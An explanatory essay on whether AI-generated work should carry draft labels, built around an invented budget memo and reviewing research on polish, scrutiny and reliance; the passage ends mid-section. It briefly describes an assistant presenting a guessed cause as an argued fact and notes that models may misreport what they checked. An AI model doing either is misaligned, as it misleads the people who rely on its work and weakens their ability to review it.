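# Marking AI output as a draft: whether assistants should signal that work is unfinished or unchecked

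## What is a draft label, and what can it tell the reader?

A draft label is a visible mark showing that a piece of work is incomplete, unchecked, doubtful or waiting for a person's approval. Such labels predate AI assistants. Companies print them on early versions of investment documents, statistical offices attach them to individual figures, and programmers put them on code that is not ready to be added to a product. Assistants such as ChatGPT give a new reason to consider draft labels, because even the first versions of the text, code and documents they produce tend to look finished.

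Most of that finished look comes from clean grammar, tidy layout and confident wording. Atlassian's *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems* describes how an assistant produces this polish by fixing grammar, adding formatting and replacing plain words with business language. An assistant can do all of this without anyone checking whether the content is right.

Suppose the head of a town's parks department asks an assistant to turn two pages of rough notes for next year's budget into a memo. The assistant returns ten clean pages with headings, tables and eighty figures. Seventy-eight of the figures come from audited accounts. The other two, the price of the mowing contract and the cost of fuel, come from the notes, where the head of parks had jotted them down from memory, and nobody has checked either against a contract or an invoice. The notes recorded that overtime rose last summer but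 gave no reason, so the assistant guessed that seasonal workers were in short supply and built the overtime section's argument on that guess. The notes also contained the line "playground repairs, ask Marta", but the memo has no section on repairs.

All ten pages of the memo look equally finished, so the finance director, who has to sign it before it goes to the town council, cannot tell by looking which figures were audited and which were recalled from memory.

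### Four different messages

The word "draft" on this memo's cover could mean any of four things, and the director would need to respond differently to each.

| The work is... | A label on the budget memo | What would clear the label |
|---|---|---|
| incomplete | "Playground repairs still to come" | Someone writes the missing section |
| unchecked | "Mowing and fuel costs copied from notes" | Someone compares both figures with the contract and the invoices |
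| doubtful | "The reason given for the overtime is a guess" | Someone finds evidence for the reason, or against it |
| awaiting approval | "Not for the council until the finance director signs" | The director signs |

These often occur together, which is probably why one word covers them all. But they can also occur separately, and fields with long experience of marking unfinished work have had to name them separately. HL7's *Composition Status*, part of a standard for exchanging health records, lists the states that a clinical document can be in. A "preliminary" document contains verified early results, but not all the results are final, so it is checked but incomplete. A "final" document is complete, an appropriate person has verified it, and no further work is planned. The list also has a vaguer state, "partial", for documents whose data may be incomplete or unverified, and a doctor who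 sees only that word can't tell which problem the document has.

Official statistics make finer distinctions. SDMX is a standard that statistical agencies use to exchange data. Its *Code list for Observation Status* (2025) gives one code to an "unvalidated" value, which the agency has passed on as it arrived, and another to a value of "low reliability", which the agency has assessed and found to be of poor quality. A "provisional" value is one that the agency calculated by its usual method and almost certainly expects to revise. Other codes cover estimates and several kinds of missing value. SDMX acknowledges that the codes represent different concepts and share a list for practical and historical reasons. The mowing price in the memo is an unvalidated value. If the director telephoned the contractor and learned that the price depended on a negotiation due to finish in March, the figure would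 become checked and provisional.

An assistant can also be confident in a claim that nobody has checked. The fuel cost is written clearly in the notes, so an assistant could be nearly certain that it copied the number correctly, and the number could still be wrong. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* makes the general point that "Confidence isn't reliability". A claim can also remain doubtful after someone checks it. Someone might look through the staff rota, find it consistent with a shortage of seasonal workers and with two other explanations, and leave the overtime section as doubtful as before.

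Approval is perhaps the easiest of the four to misread. A signature shows that someone with the authority to sign has signed, but that person may not have read page seven. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) raises this problem about CoSLR, a system in which AI helps researchers review scientific literature. Each stage of CoSLR has a checkpoint, which users can pass with a single confirmation. If many users trust output they have not checked, a checkpoint like this may show only that they reached the stage. The paper proposes varying the effort a checkpoint requires, so that at the riskiest stages users would have to open a cited source or confirm particular claims against the evidence. For the memo, the director would have to enter the mowing price from the contract itself before the signature box opened.

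### General warnings, uncertainty marks and authorship labels

Three other kinds of notice often appear on AI output, and readers can easily take them for draft labels.

A general warning is a notice, the same on every output, that the AI can make mistakes. OpenAI's help page, for example, advises using ChatGPT "as a first draft, not a final source". That is sensible advice, but it applies equally to the parks memo and to a memo in which someone has checked every figure twice, so the director learns something about the assistant from it but nothing about this particular memo.

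Uncertainty marks do vary with the content. They show how confident the system is in an answer, a step or a word, and *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that they can be numerical ("70% confident") or verbal ("probably"). A low-confidence mark overlaps with a draft label because both convey doubt. But an uncertainty mark can also report high confidence, as it might for the fuel figure, and the reader may then decide not to check something that nobody has checked. The mark's usefulness depends on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the system is right, which developers can partly train. Even a well-calibrated mark can't alert the reader to the missing section on repairs, because it applies only to what the system has written.

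An authorship label shows that AI made the content, but not whether anyone has checked it. Interfaces often use a small sparkle icon as the label. Friedman (2026), in *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling*, complains that sparkles do not always make clear which parts of a product are AI-generated. Even a clear icon would mark all ten pages of the memo the same way, because the assistant wrote both the well-founded parts and the guess.

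*Learning from AVA* (2026), which is about an AI assistant for policy and development research, describes the same gap as one between disclosure, which concerns the method, and verification, which concerns the accuracy of the output. It recommends putting verification first, with aids such as citations that lead to the exact page of a source. One kind of label covers both. *Verified, not generated* (2026) proposes it for university study materials that an AI system generates from the course's own documents and a named expert checks before release. The label discloses both the AI origin and the check. This is close to the reverse of a draft label, because it marks the work that has passed the check and leaves the rest unmarked.

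The law has also begun to link AI-authorship labels to checking, though indirectly. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this duty does not apply if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person holds legal responsibility for publishing it. Review means that someone with relevant knowledge has deliberately examined the substance, and the Commission expressly excludes spell-checking and other purely formal checks. AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030 (2024)* describes a similar exemption for AI-written clinical messages that a licensed provider has reviewed.

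So if a town in the EU posted the parks memo on its website, readers would have some reason to take a missing label as a sign of human review. They could infer less from a label, because a town can also label text it has reviewed. This labelling duty does not apply while the memo is passing between the head of parks and the finance director, because nobody has published it yet, but that is when the director most needs to know about the mowing price.

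### Who attaches the label, and to how much of the work

The model can write the label into its own text, for instance as a bracketed note after the fuel cost. It has an advantage over everyone else involved because the session record lists the files it opened, and none of them is an invoice. Models may not report such things accurately, however. The head of parks can also delete the note while tidying the page, and the note does not update if someone checks the figure on Thursday.

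The interface around the model can attach labels more systematically. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) describes such a design for software that drafts reports on medical scans. The software would show where the drafted text came from, such as a structured measurement, a comparison with an earlier report, the output of an AI model, or a finding that the radiologist has confirmed. It would also flag unsupported claims, and the radiologist could edit the draft until signing it.

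An organisation's workflow can enforce a label. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, a "pull request" is a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project. GitHub's *Draft pull requests* (2019) introduced a draft state that signals work in progress. Until someone marks a draft "Ready for review", nobody can merge it and the site does not notify the people responsible for that part of the code. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes a separate rule for code from Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant. Where a project requires approvals, approval from the person who asked Copilot for the work does not count towards the required number, so another reviewer must approve it. The equivalent for the memo would be a rule that the head of parks cannot approve it.

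Legislators and regulators can go further and prescribe the wording. FindLaw, a legal reference site, reproduces a United States rule on offering securities before the regulator has qualified the offer. The front page must carry the caption "Preliminary Offering Circular", the date, and a prominent legend stating that the information is subject to completion or amendment and that nobody may yet sell the securities. That legend is more specific than most labels on AI output. It combines two of the four messages, incompleteness and missing approval, and states what the reader may not do yet.

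A label's scope matters as much as who attaches it. Atlassian suggests the label "Status: Early Draft", which covers a whole document. A label can also cover one section, such as the overtime argument, or one claim, as the SDMX codes do for single figures.

Suppose the director has time to check ten of the memo's eighty figures. If only the cover is labeled and the director picks ten at random, the chance of including at least one of the two unchecked figures is 1 − (70 × 69)/(80 × 79), or about 24%, and the chance of including both is about 1.4%. If the two figures themselves were labeled, the director would need to check only those two. A real director would do better than chance, since an experienced one may know that mowing contracts change every year, but the cover label doesn't help the director choose which figures to check.

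With finer labels, readers also have to decide how to interpret the parts that have none. Under SDMX's rule, users can assume that a figure with no code is "normal", which usually implies that the agency has enough confidence in it. This avoids a lot of clutter, but it gives false assurance whenever a mark is forgotten. If the assistant labelled the mowing price and missed the fuel cost, the director would have more reason to trust the fuel cost than if the memo had no labels. Marking the checked figures instead, as in *Verified, not generated*, would take seventy-eight marks rather than two, but a forgotten mark would lead only to an unnecessary check.

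### Reliance and the two ways of failing

Scrutiny is the director's effort to find faults in the memo by questioning the argument, checking facts and looking for what is missing. Reliance is acting on the memo, for example by sending it to the council. It differs from trust, which is an attitude. A director can distrust the assistant and still sign the memo because the council meets at six.

Overreliance is acting on an output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts that automation research has long treated the two as opposite failures, called misuse and disuse. It also stresses that overreliance is typically unintentional, as when the director signs the memo with the wrong mowing price without meaning to leave the budget to a machine.

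Suppose the memo has the right fuel cost but the wrong mowing price. It also misses that a run of storms caused the overtime, and it omits expensive playground repairs. The memo then has three serious errors. The catch rate is the share of serious errors that the reader finds before anyone uses the work, so a director who spots the mowing price and the missing repairs has a catch rate of two thirds.

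The catch rate can mislead on its own. A director who challenged everything would catch nearly 100% of errors but would also challenge seventy-nine correct figures, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that any test of catching AI errors must also measure whether people leave correct output alone. Overall accuracy is misleading too, because a director who accepted every figure unread would be right seventy-nine times out of eighty. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) does not count this as appropriate reliance, since the user is merely complying with an accurate system. Appropriate reliance requires the reader to tell right output from wrong and act on the difference.

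Labelling can also fail in two ways. A label can be missing from unfinished work that looks finished, like the parks memo. There is evidence that people scrutinize polished work less, which would make the omission worse. A label can also cast doubt on sound work. Suppose the assistant copied one page of audited accounts into a table and someone compared every line. If the table still arrived under the heading "unchecked draft", the director might waste an afternoon repeating the comparison or leave a correct table out of the budget.

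Neither failure necessarily leads to a bad decision. A careful director may catch the mowing price without a label, and a busy one may ignore the needless warning and lose nothing. An assistant can avoid sending out unfinished work unmarked by labeling everything, or avoid casting doubt on sound work by labeling nothing, but only by accepting the other failure in full. Under either policy, the director learns nothing about the next memo from whether it has a label. To help, the label has to appear more often on memos that need work than on memos that do not.

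## Why does finished-looking work get less scrutiny?

Before AI assistants, readers could learn something from how finished a document looked. The head of parks would have needed an afternoon to turn rough notes into ten clean pages. Rereading the budget memo and typing each figure into a table gave the writer a chance to notice that the mowing price came from memory. People also tend to settle the content before they tidy the document. A finance director who had read a few hundred memos would probably have found fewer mistakes in the tidy ones and sensibly learned to spend more time on the others. An assistant now does the tidying in a minute, without checking the mowing price against the contract, but readers may still give tidy memos less scrutiny.

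### Polish as a clue to checking

Polish can quickly lose its value as a clue that a memo has been checked. In an invented example, 200 memos reach the director, and someone has checked half of them. If 80% of the checked memos look polished and only 20% of the unchecked ones do, then 80 of the 100 polished memos have been checked. A polished memo therefore has an 80% chance of having been checked, compared with 50% for memos overall. If every department then starts using an assistant and the shares that look polished rise to 95% and 90%, only 95 of the 185 polished memos have been checked, or about 51%.

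| 200 memos | Polished | Rough | Chance that a polished memo is a checked one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before assistants | 80 checked, 20 unchecked | 20 checked, 80 unchecked | 80% |
| With assistants | 95 checked, 90 unchecked | 5 checked, 10 unchecked | 51% |

A director who kept reading only the rough memos closely would let far more unchecked ones through. With assistants, the director would closely read 15 memos, down from 100 before, and miss 90 unchecked ones, up from 20. The director might see this as an improvement, since so few memos now look as if they need work.

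*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) makes the same argument about scientific results, using a likelihood ratio. The ratio is the chance that sound work looks convincing divided by the chance that unsound work does. Multiplying the odds that a piece of work is sound by this ratio gives the odds after seeing that it looks convincing. For the memos, with "checked" in place of "sound", the ratio falls from 4 (0.80/0.20) to about 1.06 (0.95/0.90), close to the value of 1 at which a convincing look is no evidence that a memo was checked.

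They point out that sound work usually looked convincing already, so nearly all the damage comes from the bottom of the fraction. The same is true of the memos. If assistants had raised only the share of checked memos that look polished, from 80% to 95%, polish would have become a slightly better clue than before, with 83% of polished memos having been checked. If they had raised only the share of unchecked memos that look polished, from 20% to 90%, that figure would have been 47%, making a polished memo slightly less likely than average to have been checked.

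Kamitani and Shirakawa also argue that polishing cannot add evidence. Information about whether a claim is true comes from the primary data, and later processing can preserve or lose that information but can't add to it. The mowing price in the memo came from the notes, so adding a heading, a table and a confident sentence around it gives the director no more information about what the contractor charges.

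This holds only if no new information is added while the memo is being prepared. Human authors often did add some. The head of parks, for example, might have opened the contract while building the table. An assistant with access to the town's files could open it too. So the argument doesn't imply that AI-written memos contain more errors than hand-written ones, only that the director can no longer tell much about a memo's accuracy from how it looks.

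A careful reader should conclude that, but actual readers may keep the old habit. The evidence on whether they do comes from psychology, design and records of how people use assistants.

### Does easy reading make a claim seem truer?

Psychologists have a related explanation based on processing fluency, which is how easy or difficult a mental process such as reading feels. This explanation doesn't require readers to reason about who checked the work. People learn over time that easily processed statements tend to be true, and they come to use the ease itself as a sign of truth, according to the account that *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* describes as the most commonly cited. Clean grammar and tidy layout make a memo easier to read, so they might also make its claims seem truer.

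In the original experiment on visual ease, reported in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz asked 229 undergraduates whether statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" were true. Each student judged 32 statements, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones, shown on a white background in colours that were easy to read (strong blue or red) or harder to read (green, yellow or light blue). The students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than the harder-to-read ones, which they judged true at about chance level.

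Wording can have a similar effect. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a literature review, describes an experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh in which people judged aphorisms more accurate when they rhymed.

The effect of colour is small, however. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, compare effect sizes using d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. Reber and Schwarz's result is 0.13. Repeating a statement, the best-known way of making it seem truer, has an effect of 0.49 in a meta-analysis of 70 studies. Results from other experiments on visual ease vary widely. Parks and Toth (2006) found no significant main effect, while Unkelbach (2007) found effects larger than 1.

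The effect may also be unreliable. Aktepe and Heck (2024), in *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments*, ran two online studies, one of them preregistered, to replicate a later version of the colour experiment. That version had found that a statement seems especially true when it is suddenly easier to read than the ones before it. Aktepe and Heck found no effect of either colour contrast or a sudden switch in contrast on judgements of truth, even though participants read the high-contrast statements faster, which indicates that the colours did make them easier to read. After combining their results with the published studies, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

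Even if the effect is solid, the experiments differ from the case of the parks memo. Participants judged isolated pieces of trivia that most of them could not have known, and nobody asked them to check a source or notice a missing section. The colour experiments also made letters easier to see, whereas an assistant mostly makes text better organised and better phrased.

Repetition is a better-supported explanation and could matter more here. If an assistant puts the mowing price in the summary, a table and the closing paragraph, the director sees the same unchecked number three times. Applying the research to this case is a guess, though, because the experiments used separate statements, and repetition within one document may work differently.

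The same research bears on whether readers can drop the old habit. Silva and colleagues describe an experiment in which Unkelbach (2007) always showed true statements in faint colours and false ones in strong colours, and gave participants feedback after each answer. Participants then judged new statements without feedback and still rated the faint ones truer, reversing the usual preference for strong colours within a single session. When Silva and colleagues tried similar training with repetition, the reversal was harder to produce. In their second experiment, a reversal learned with colour did not carry over to repetition.

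People can evidently unlearn a cue when the feedback is immediate and consistent. The finance director doesn't get that kind of feedback. If the mowing price is wrong, the error shows up when the invoice arrives in the spring, and by then nobody remembers how tidy the memo looked.

### Sketches, mock-ups and planted errors

Designers and programmers worried about finished-looking work long before AI assistants existed. In *The Iceberg Secret, Revealed* (Joel on Software, 2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky warned that people who don't program judge software by its screen. He estimated that the user interface takes about 10% of the work, but said that a client who sees a beautiful screen thinks the program is almost done. He advised making the unfinished parts look unfinished, for instance by using scrawls as toolbar icons until the functions behind them existed.

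Kathy Sierra gave similar advice in "Don't make the Demo look Done", a December 2006 post on the blog Creating Passionate Users: "How 'done' something looks should match how 'done' something is" (quoted in mouser, *Latest Creating Passionate Users Essay*, 2006). She was partly concerned with clients' expectations, but she also argued that people give narrower comments the more finished a demo looks, and tend to comment on the idea as a whole when it looks less finished (summarised in Best of 3, *What shall we tell them?*, 2007).

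An earlier account by the designer Yin Yin Wong (1992) fits this. *Effect of Fidelity in Diagram Presentation*, by Yeung, Plimmer and colleagues, reports that when Wong showed colleagues and clients a working prototype, she hoped for comments on the overall design but got comments on colours and fonts. She began converting computer prototypes back into paper sketches to get the feedback she needed.

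Black (1990) found that students who started their designs on a computer limited themselves to what they could easily do with the software. Students who started by hand did not, and they learned more of the software in order to carry out their ideas. This suggests that giving work a finished form early can narrow it before any reviewer sees it, although the finding is about how designs are made rather than how closely they are checked.

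Miksovsky (2006), a software designer who drew early screens in ink to avoid the temptation to polish them, thought that reviewers felt free to ask for something completely different because they assumed a sketch had taken little work. If that is the reason, a polished look may do little to discourage criticism of AI output, since people know that the assistant took a minute. It could still discourage criticism of the parks memo, which arrives under a colleague's name.

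A rough look doesn't always help, though. Spolsky describes demonstrating a web project whose code was almost complete but which still had plain fonts, no colour and a lot of wasted space. The clients spent the whole meeting complaining about how it looked and would not discuss what it did. A pencil sketch perhaps avoids this because nobody mistakes it for an attempt at the final appearance, as they can with a plain screen.

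These are practitioners' recollections. Schumann, Strothotte and colleagues surveyed architects more systematically in *Assessing the Effect of Non-Photorealistic Rendered Images in CAD* (1996). They had written software that turns a computer model of a building into something like a pencil drawing, and they wanted to know whether such drawings were useful. They gave a questionnaire to about 150 architects and architecture students in Germany, and 54 returned it. Each respondent saw the same design as an exact line plot, a shaded image and a computer-made sketch, and chose which to show a client.

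| Occasion | Sketch | Line plot | Shaded image |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 53% | 33% | 22% |
| Final presentation | 8% | 50% | 42% |

These percentages cover only the about 36 respondents who regularly used computer-aided design, so the 8% in the bottom row is three architects. Those who preferred the sketch for a first draft generally said it best showed that the design was preliminary and kept attention off undecided details.

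The questionnaire also asked respondents how they would go about changing the design. For the sketch, 69% would draw directly on the image, compared with 33% for the shaded image. The other methods (describing the change, pointing, or drawing on a separate sheet) were about equally common for the two images. Respondents also rated the sketch as better at stimulating discussion than either alternative.

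Schumann and colleagues explain this partly through the art historian Ernst Gombrich's idea of projection, in which viewers fill in the vague parts of a picture from their own experience. A sketch has more of these parts than a shaded image does. Miksovsky's explanation is instead about how much work the viewer thinks went into the picture. An assistant's memo that fills every section and gives a reason for the overtime leaves few such gaps, even where it should leave them.

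However, respondents found the line plot significantly more comprehensible, recognisable and clear than the sketch. Making work look rough may invite changes but also make its contents harder to see, which would be a problem for a finance director who needs to read the figures.

The bigger limitation is that the architects only reported what they would do and never had to look for a mistake. A person who says that a sketch invites changes might find just as many faults in a shaded image. The architects also saw all three images together, which made the contrast obvious.

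Yeung and colleagues had people look for mistakes in five designs for online forms, each with 58 elements and 22 deliberate violations of design guidelines. They prepared each design at four levels of finish, from hand-drawn to fully tidied. Software smoothed the lines, evened out the sizes, aligned the boxes and replaced the handwriting with increasingly formal fonts, ending in Times New Roman. The hand-drawn level appeared both on paper and on a tablet computer, and the other levels appeared only on the tablet.

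Thirty students each worked on all five versions, with a different form each time and in varying order. For each form, they had a description of its purpose and up to 12 minutes to improve it. They corrected fewer of the planted errors the more finished the form looked.

Some of that trend comes from using a tablet, since students corrected 2.37 more errors on paper than in the same hand-drawn style on the screen. But appearance also mattered on the tablet, where they corrected significantly fewer errors in the fully tidied form than in the hand-drawn or slightly tidied ones. Neighbouring levels of tidiness did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives little reason to think that any single step of tidying caused the drop.

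Even so, 17 of the 30 students liked the tidy version best, and 20 liked the hand-drawn tablet version least. If a company made its assistant produce rough-looking drafts, users would probably complain, even if they reviewed those drafts better.

Because the students marked their changes on the form itself, errors they noticed but left alone counted the same as errors they missed. Two earlier studies cited by Yeung and colleagues suggest this distinction may matter. Plimmer and Apperley (2004) found that people made more substantive changes to an informal version of a design than to a formal one, though participants believed they had made more to the formal version because they had spent longer tidying it. Walker and colleagues (2002), by contrast, asked people to identify usability problems and found no difference between rough and finished versions, or between paper and screen.

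A finished look may discourage people from changing things more than it hides faults from them, which would reconcile these results. A single null result is weak evidence for that, and the studies differed in other ways, including whether people could click through the designs. This would matter little to the council, because a director who questions the mowing price but feels the memo is too far along to reopen sends on the same wrong number as one who never noticed it.

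### What people do with AI output

None of these studies involved AI. The closest evidence from actual AI use comes from the AI Fluency Index (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, sampled 9,830 conversations from one week, each with several exchanges. It used AI models to classify whether the user had shown each of 11 behaviours that it regards as signs of skilled use. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude had produced an "artifact", such as a document, code or an interactive tool. Users in those conversations gave more direction but showed less scrutiny than users in the others.

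| What the user did | Difference in conversations with artifacts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Iterated on the work | +9.7 |
| Questioned the reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |

The three falls are modest, but they are unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error of each difference is at most about 1.5 percentage points. It is also a little surprising that users working on artifacts questioned Claude less, since they iterated more. Across the whole sample, users who iterated were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who did not, and four times as likely to identify missing context.

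Anthropic offers three possible explanations. Claude's output may look so polished and functional that users see no need to question it further. The artifacts may also come from tasks where factual precision matters less than looks or function, such as designing an interface. Or users may check the work elsewhere, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague.

There is some evidence that people check Claude's work in ways that may not appear in their conversations with it. Anthropic interviewed 129 people who had signed up for its training courses for *How people check Claude's work* (September 2026), and 51% described verifying the work against something external, such as source documents, their own data, another person or another AI. For code, this usually meant running tests.

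But these were keen and experienced users who had volunteered to talk about their habits, so the share among ordinary users could be much lower. They rated their ability to judge whether work was complete at 3.5 out of 5, slightly below their ability to judge whether it was correct (3.7). Missing context also showed the largest fall in the Fluency Index, though that result comes from a different group of people.

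The extra direction users gave could also explain part of the fall. Someone who sets out the goal, the format and several examples at the start may have less missing context to point out later.

The Fluency Index compares artifacts with ordinary replies, which can also be fluent and well laid out, so it doesn't measure polish. A more direct test would compare polished and plain artifacts for the same task.

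*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) covers a much larger set of conversations, none of them with Claude. It uses 489,283 pairs from two public datasets, each made up of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. An AI model sorted the messages by whether the user checked the answer (asked for evidence or confirmation), challenged it (disputed it or offered a correction), or accepted it (carried on). Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 pairs in which they replied to something checkable.

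The rate varied greatly between conversations. Among those with at least five such exchanges, the tenth with the most scrutiny had rates above 70%. This group made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help, 12.4% of those that began with a request for information, and only 5.2% of those about writing.

Those differences support Anthropic's suggestion that the task matters, though they don't show whether it would raise or lower the scrutiny rate in the Fluency Index. Many artifacts are documents, which would lower the rate, and many are code, which might raise it. Biswas and Lin also tried to predict users' responses. Predictions based on the opening topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation scored 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on features of the assistant's answer scored 0.55. Both were weak, but the task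 predicted responses slightly better than the answer's wording did.

They measured one surface quality that resembles polish: language that invokes research, reports or experts. It appeared in 31.9% of answers, while only 1.33% of answers contained a web address that the user could follow. The first figure is probably too high, because a small manual check found that about a third of the detected cases were wrongly flagged, but the gap remains large after correction.

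Biswas and Lin found that users checked and challenged answers somewhat more when the tone was authoritative. This doesn't show that the tone made users suspicious, since assistants may invoke experts more often on disputed questions, where users would push back anyway. But it is evidence against a simple rule that an authoritative tone makes people accept what they read.

Biswas and Lin could analyse only answers that received a reply, so their dataset leaves out any user who copied a finished memo out of the chat and never wrote back. The head of parks may well be such a user. When a user did reply and carry on, Biswas and Lin counted that as accepting the answer, even if the user had spent ten minutes checking it in another window.

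*Usable Is Not Enough* surveyed 63 people who had used CoSLR for about 15 minutes, asking how far they trusted its summaries and reports without additional human checking. The average answer was 3.02 on a five-point scale, the lowest for any positively worded question, and 22 people (35%) answered 4 or 5. People who expected the system to save them more time also tended to trust unchecked output more, with a correlation of 0.30.

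The paper suggests that fluent, confident and well-structured output may make users feel less need to check it, but the survey couldn't test this. It had no comparison group that saw plainer output, and the researchers didn't observe whether people who reported high trust skipped checks. They also didn't measure how accurate the summaries were, so a trust rating of 4 might have been reasonable.

### Cause and correlation

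To show that a finished look reduces scrutiny, a study has to change the appearance of the work while keeping the content the same. Yeung and colleagues did this with web forms and found that appearance affected how many errors people corrected. Reber and Schwarz varied the colour of sentences and found a small effect on belief, which later researchers struggled to reproduce. The architects' answers, the designers' stories and all the figures on AI use lack this kind of control.

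Polish still seems likely to reduce scrutiny of AI output to some degree. Readers had good reason to get into the habit of checking polished work less, they get little feedback that would correct it, and the best experiment on appearance also suggests this effect. But 30 students correcting web forms are a weak basis for estimating how many errors a finance director would miss in a memo. The three falls in the Fluency Index can't provide that estimate either, because polish might explain all of them or none. Separating the effect of polish from the effects of the task and of checking done elsewhere requires a controlled test of AI polish, which researchers have now attempted.

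## Does an "early draft" label bring the scrutiny back?

The Teamwork Lab at Atlassian, which makes workplace software, tested the effect of AI polish and a possible remedy by asking office workers to review a colleague's proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. It recruited 950 people and analysed the 903 responses that remained after it dropped suspicious ones. Each reviewer saw one of three versions, assigned at random: an unpolished draft, an AI-polished one, or an AI-polished one with the line "Status: Early Draft" and an explicit request for feedback.

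The researchers planted two flaws in the proposal, which was to build a self-help website. It had no plan for getting employees to visit the site, and it measured success by site traffic, although the aim was to reduce help-desk requests. A careful reader could find both flaws from the proposal alone, whereas checking the mowing price in the parks memo requires another document.

| Measure | Unpolished | Polished | Polished, with label and request |
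|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged the missing plan | baseline | 22% less likely | not published |
| Flagged the wrong measure of success | baseline | 15% less likely | not published |
| Time spent reviewing | baseline | 62% longer | not published |
| Willingness to critique | baseline | 18% lower | back to baseline |
| Rated the draft highly finalised | about 15% (calculated) | 37% | 21% |
| Agreed that the author put in high effort | about 38% (calculated) | 64% | 69% |

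### Fewer flaws found, in more time

Reviewers were less likely to notice either flaw in the polished version, but Atlassian published only relative changes, so the absolute size of the drop is unclear. If 50% of reviewers noticed the missing plan in the unpolished version, 39% noticed it in the polished one. If only 20% noticed it in the unpolished version, about 16% did in the polished one. With roughly 300 reviewers per version, a fall from 50% to 39% would be hard to attribute to chance, but a fall from 20% to 16% could easily be chance. The 15% drop for the other flaw is even less certain.

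Oddly, reviewers read the polished version 31% more slowly and spent 62% more time on it overall. If their speed fell by 31%, each word took about 1.45 times as long. Assuming that most of the review time went on reading, the polished text was probably also about 12% longer (1.62/1.45 ≈ 1.12).

People found less wrong with the polished proposal even though it was apparently harder to read. A simple fluency account, in which easy reading makes claims seem truer, doesn't predict this. Perhaps the proposal looked finished, so people read it to understand it and didn't look for faults. Or perhaps the flaws were harder to see in longer, denser prose. A label could prompt readers to look for faults, but it wouldn't make the prose any shorter or less dense. Atlassian has not published the detection figures for the labelled version, which would help to separate these explanations.

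Readability may work differently in other kinds of writing. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) studied researchers editing abstracts, the short summaries at the start of scientific papers. Researchers who didn't know where an abstract came from saw AI-written ones as closer to ready for submission and intended to change them less. They also made substantially fewer edits to them, mostly because of properties of the text such as its readability.

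### What the label restored

The label clearly made the polished proposal look less finished. Atlassian reports that polish made reviewers 2.5 times as likely to rate the draft highly finalised, which puts the unpolished version near 15% (37% divided by 2.5). The label therefore removed about 16 of the 22 percentage points that polish had added. If the 2.5 is an odds ratio, the unpolished figure would be about 19%, and the label would have undone nearly all of the increase.

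With the label, people were as willing to critique polished work as unpolished work. The label also didn't seem to reduce the credit the author got. Atlassian concludes that it increased perceived effort, from 64% to 69%, but a five-point gap between groups of about 300 could easily be chance. A safer conclusion is that a head of parks who labelled a tidy memo an early draft would probably still get credit for the work.

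Atlassian says that the label and the request "almost entirely" negate the effect of polish, but its figures cover reviewers' impressions and willingness to comment, not how many problems they catch. This gap matters because a willing reviewer may still comment on the wrong things, as Wong's clients did when they discussed the fonts in her prototypes.

Another problem is that the label always came with a request for feedback. Asking colleagues what is wrong with a proposal gives them permission to criticise it, and that alone might explain the recovery. If so, an assistant that only printed "early draft" on every memo would leave out the more useful part of the treatment. Atlassian also didn't test the label on the unpolished version, so the label may draw more criticism of any document, polished or not.

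The sender matters too. Reviewers believed that a colleague had sent the proposal, and people often soften criticism of a colleague's work. A draft label may help by making criticism feel less rude. Readers don't need to worry about being rude to an AI assistant, so the label would have to help in another way, presumably by making them aware that the work needs checking.

An AI model coded the written answers, which involved judgment calls such as whether "how will people hear about this?" counted as noticing the missing plan. Random coding mistakes would tend to shrink the differences between versions. They would create a false difference only if the model coded answers about one version more leniently. Atlassian reports no comparison with human coders. The experiment used one proposal, which each person saw once, so it can't show whether the label's effect would fade with repetition.

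### Are older reviewers immune?

Atlassian found that entry-level employees and people under 30 were much less likely to spot flaws in polished work. Polish made no meaningful difference for managers and people aged 46 and over, whose experience Atlassian describes as a firewall.

This may be too strong. Dividing 903 people among three versions and three age bands leaves an average of about 100 in each combination. With groups that size, a fall from 50% to 39% would be only about 1.6 times its standard error, so a real effect on older reviewers could easily go undetected. Older employees are also more likely to be managers, so the age and seniority results may largely describe the same people.

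*Accepted with Minor Revisions* offers some independent support for the idea that expertise protects people. In that study, people with doctorates made substantially more edits to AI-generated abstracts, reversing the average pattern, while frequent use of AI made no detectable difference. If the protection comes from experience in the subject, the finance director might need the label less than a junior analyst who reads the memo first.

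### Why admitting to AI use costs trust

The head of parks could write "made with AI" on the memo instead, but that authorship label would probably lower the director's opinion of them.

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran with more than 5,000 participants. In every experiment, people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Softer wording didn't prevent the loss of trust, even when the disclosure said that a human had reviewed the AI's output.

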